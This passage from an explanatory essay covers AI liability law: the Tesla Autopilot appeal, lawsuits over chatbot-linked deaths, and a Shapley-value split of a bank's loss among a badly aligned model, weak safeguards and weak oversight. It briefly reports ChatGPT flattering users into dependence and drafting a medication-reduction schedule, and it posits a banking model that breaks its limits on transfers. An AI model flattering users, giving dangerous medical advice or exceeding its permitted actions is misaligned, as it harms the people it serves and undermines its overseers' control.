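Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge later declined to set the verdict aside (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The appeal was pending as of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) latest update on 9 July 2026.

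Business groups support Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made it. The brief adds that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane could also stop for nonexistent ones and cause other crashes. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects mainly to the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

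The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million.

The argument about 2019 cars matters for AI too, because if courts treat common practice as good enough, a developer can defend weak safeguards by showing that its rivals' are just as weak. This would be harder where a safeguard against the same weakness is already known to work elsewhere. FAR.AI found that this was true of every weakness in its comparison of four models.

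### Chatbots and deaths

According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The company had argued that constitutional free speech protections barred them, but Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a ruling on whether the allegations were true. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy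 protection three days earlier.

Conway's distinction makes it easier to sue over the safeguards and features a developer chose than over what the model wrote. Suits by American states also focus on company conduct. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite the model's flattery as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent on ChatGPT, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that OpenAI misled its customers.

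Families suing OpenAI face that harder task. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). More suits have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports one by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's epilepsy medication before she died. The families were still pursuing their cases on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

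A federal judge has let a related murder-suicide case continue alongside the one in state court. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about harm to users and harm to others. Two families could therefore prove the same model behavior but get different results because of what the developer knew about each risk.

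### Dividing the bank's risk

A jury can assign percentages of responsibility without explaining how it reached them. Mathematical methods are more explicit. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves together among its members, and the same method can divide a risk among the faults that contribute to it.

Imagine that the bank's three faults arrive one at a time. Each receives the risk it adds on arrival:

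added risk = risk just after the fault arrives − risk just before

The answer depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages the answers from every possible order. The calculation uses the earlier chances of harm: 2% for the badly aligned model alone (M), 1% each for missing safeguards (D) or missing oversight (U) alone, 20% for M and D, 10% for M and U, 3% for D and U, and 50% for all three.

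| Order of arrival | Added by M | Added by D | Added by U |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, U | 2 | 18 | 30 |
| M, U, D | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| D, M, U | 19 | 1 | 30 |
| D, U, M | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| U, M, D | 9 | 40 | 1 |
| U, D, M | 47 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **21** | **17** | **12** |

The averages add up to the full 50 points, so M accounts for 42% of the risk, D for 34% and U for 24%. The method gives equal shares to faults with the same effects and no share to a fault that never adds risk. Simpler rules can give similar results. For example, scaling the but-for effects of 47, 40 and 30 points to total 100% gives 40%, 34% and 26%.

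The result also depends on how participants are counted. The developer is responsible for its safeguards and trained the model, so one could treat M and D as a single participant. The developer's combined faults add 20 points if they are counted before the bank's and 49 if they are counted after. The average is 34.5 points, so the developer's share of the risk is 69% and the bank's is 31%. If M and D are treated separately, their shares add up to 76%. Both calculations apply Shapley's method correctly, so a court would need a reason outside the mathematics to choose between them.

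### Who should carry the model's share?

A model has no money, so a court that starts with three separate shares has to assign the model's 42% to someone.

| Who carries the model's 42% | Developer's total | Bank's total |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 76% | 24% |
| The bank | 34% | 66% |
| Both, in proportion to their own faults | 59% | 41% |

*The Conscience Fallacy* proposes holding people and institutions responsible for an AI system's actions according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. These tests usually point to the developer, but they can point to different companies.

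**Knowledge.** The developer usually knows more than the bank about how the model fails. If the developer's tests showed that the model sometimes broke limits and it didn't tell the bank, it has a weak argument for splitting the 42% with the bank. If the bank ignored a clear warning from the developer, part of that share should move to the bank. If neither could have known, this factor gives no reason to assign more responsibility to either.

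Only the developer can retrain a closed model, and this control supports giving it the 76%. The bank has more control if it retrains an open model on its own data or writes instructions that push the model to break limits. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

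The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. For one bank, safeguards and oversight together cost less than repairing the model and leave slightly less risk, so the cheapest solution is for both companies to act without repairing the model.

This changes when many banks use the same model. The developer pays once to repair the model and add safeguards, while every bank has to pay for its own oversight. With *n* banks, each facing harm worth 100 units, the total costs of the two best approaches are:

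safeguards and oversight = 10 + 5*n* + 2*n* = 10 + 7*n*

model repair and safeguards = 50 + *n*

With one bank, these come to 17 and 51 units. With seven banks, they come to 59 and 57, so repairing the model becomes cheaper. With a hundred banks, they come to 710 and 150. A developer with many customers can therefore be the least-cost avoider even if any single bank could supervise its own assistant for less than the repair would cost. The argument is weaker if the banks use the model so differently that one repair would not work for all of them, or if nobody knows how to repair the model.

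Even if 76% is the developer's fair share of responsibility, it may be a poor basis for dividing damages. As the earlier comparison showed, a bank that pays for only about a quarter of the harm has too little reason to add oversight when the developer already has safeguards. A court or legislature could still use these percentages to divide damages between the companies, but separately require the bank to supervise its assistant and penalize the bank if it doesn't.

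### What evidence would a court need?

A court would first need the exact version of the model, its instructions, its safeguards and the bank's settings. Developers replace models often, so someone would have to preserve these soon after the accident. Experts could then rerun similar tasks with different combinations of faults, as in the crossed experiment described earlier.

They would also have to agree on what a "repaired" model is. The victims' lawyers might compare the bank's model with the best one on the market, while the developer might compare it with an average one. Because models differ so much, this choice could change the model's share more than any error in the measurements. The fairest comparison would probably be with a model the developer could have built at the time for a reasonable cost, much as courts ask whether a manufacturer had a reasonable alternative design.

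The shares depend more on the larger risks than on the smaller ones. If the risk from M alone were 4% instead of 2%, the shares would change only slightly, to 43%, 33% and 23%. If the risk from M and D together were 10% instead of 20%, the bank's share would rise from 24% to 31%. The larger risks are also easier to measure. By the usual statistical standards, experts need about 200 runs of each combination to distinguish 20% from 10%, but about 2,300 to distinguish 2% from 1%.

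Human oversight is harder to rerun. The bank could test its reviewers with planted errors, but they may check more carefully than usual if they know a lawsuit depends on the result. Records from before the accident would be better evidence, especially records of staffing levels and of how often reviewers caught mistakes.

Average risks may also be a poor guide to the case in court. If the logs show that a reviewer saw the bad transfer, understood the problem and approved it anyway, the court should give that more weight than the bank's average error rate. Internal messages could show what each company knew, which reruns cannot. The experts should therefore give the court a range for each share and explain which assumptions it depends on. If a reasonable range for the developer were 60% to 80%, the court could confidently make the developer pay more than the bank, but a figure of exactly 76%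 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.
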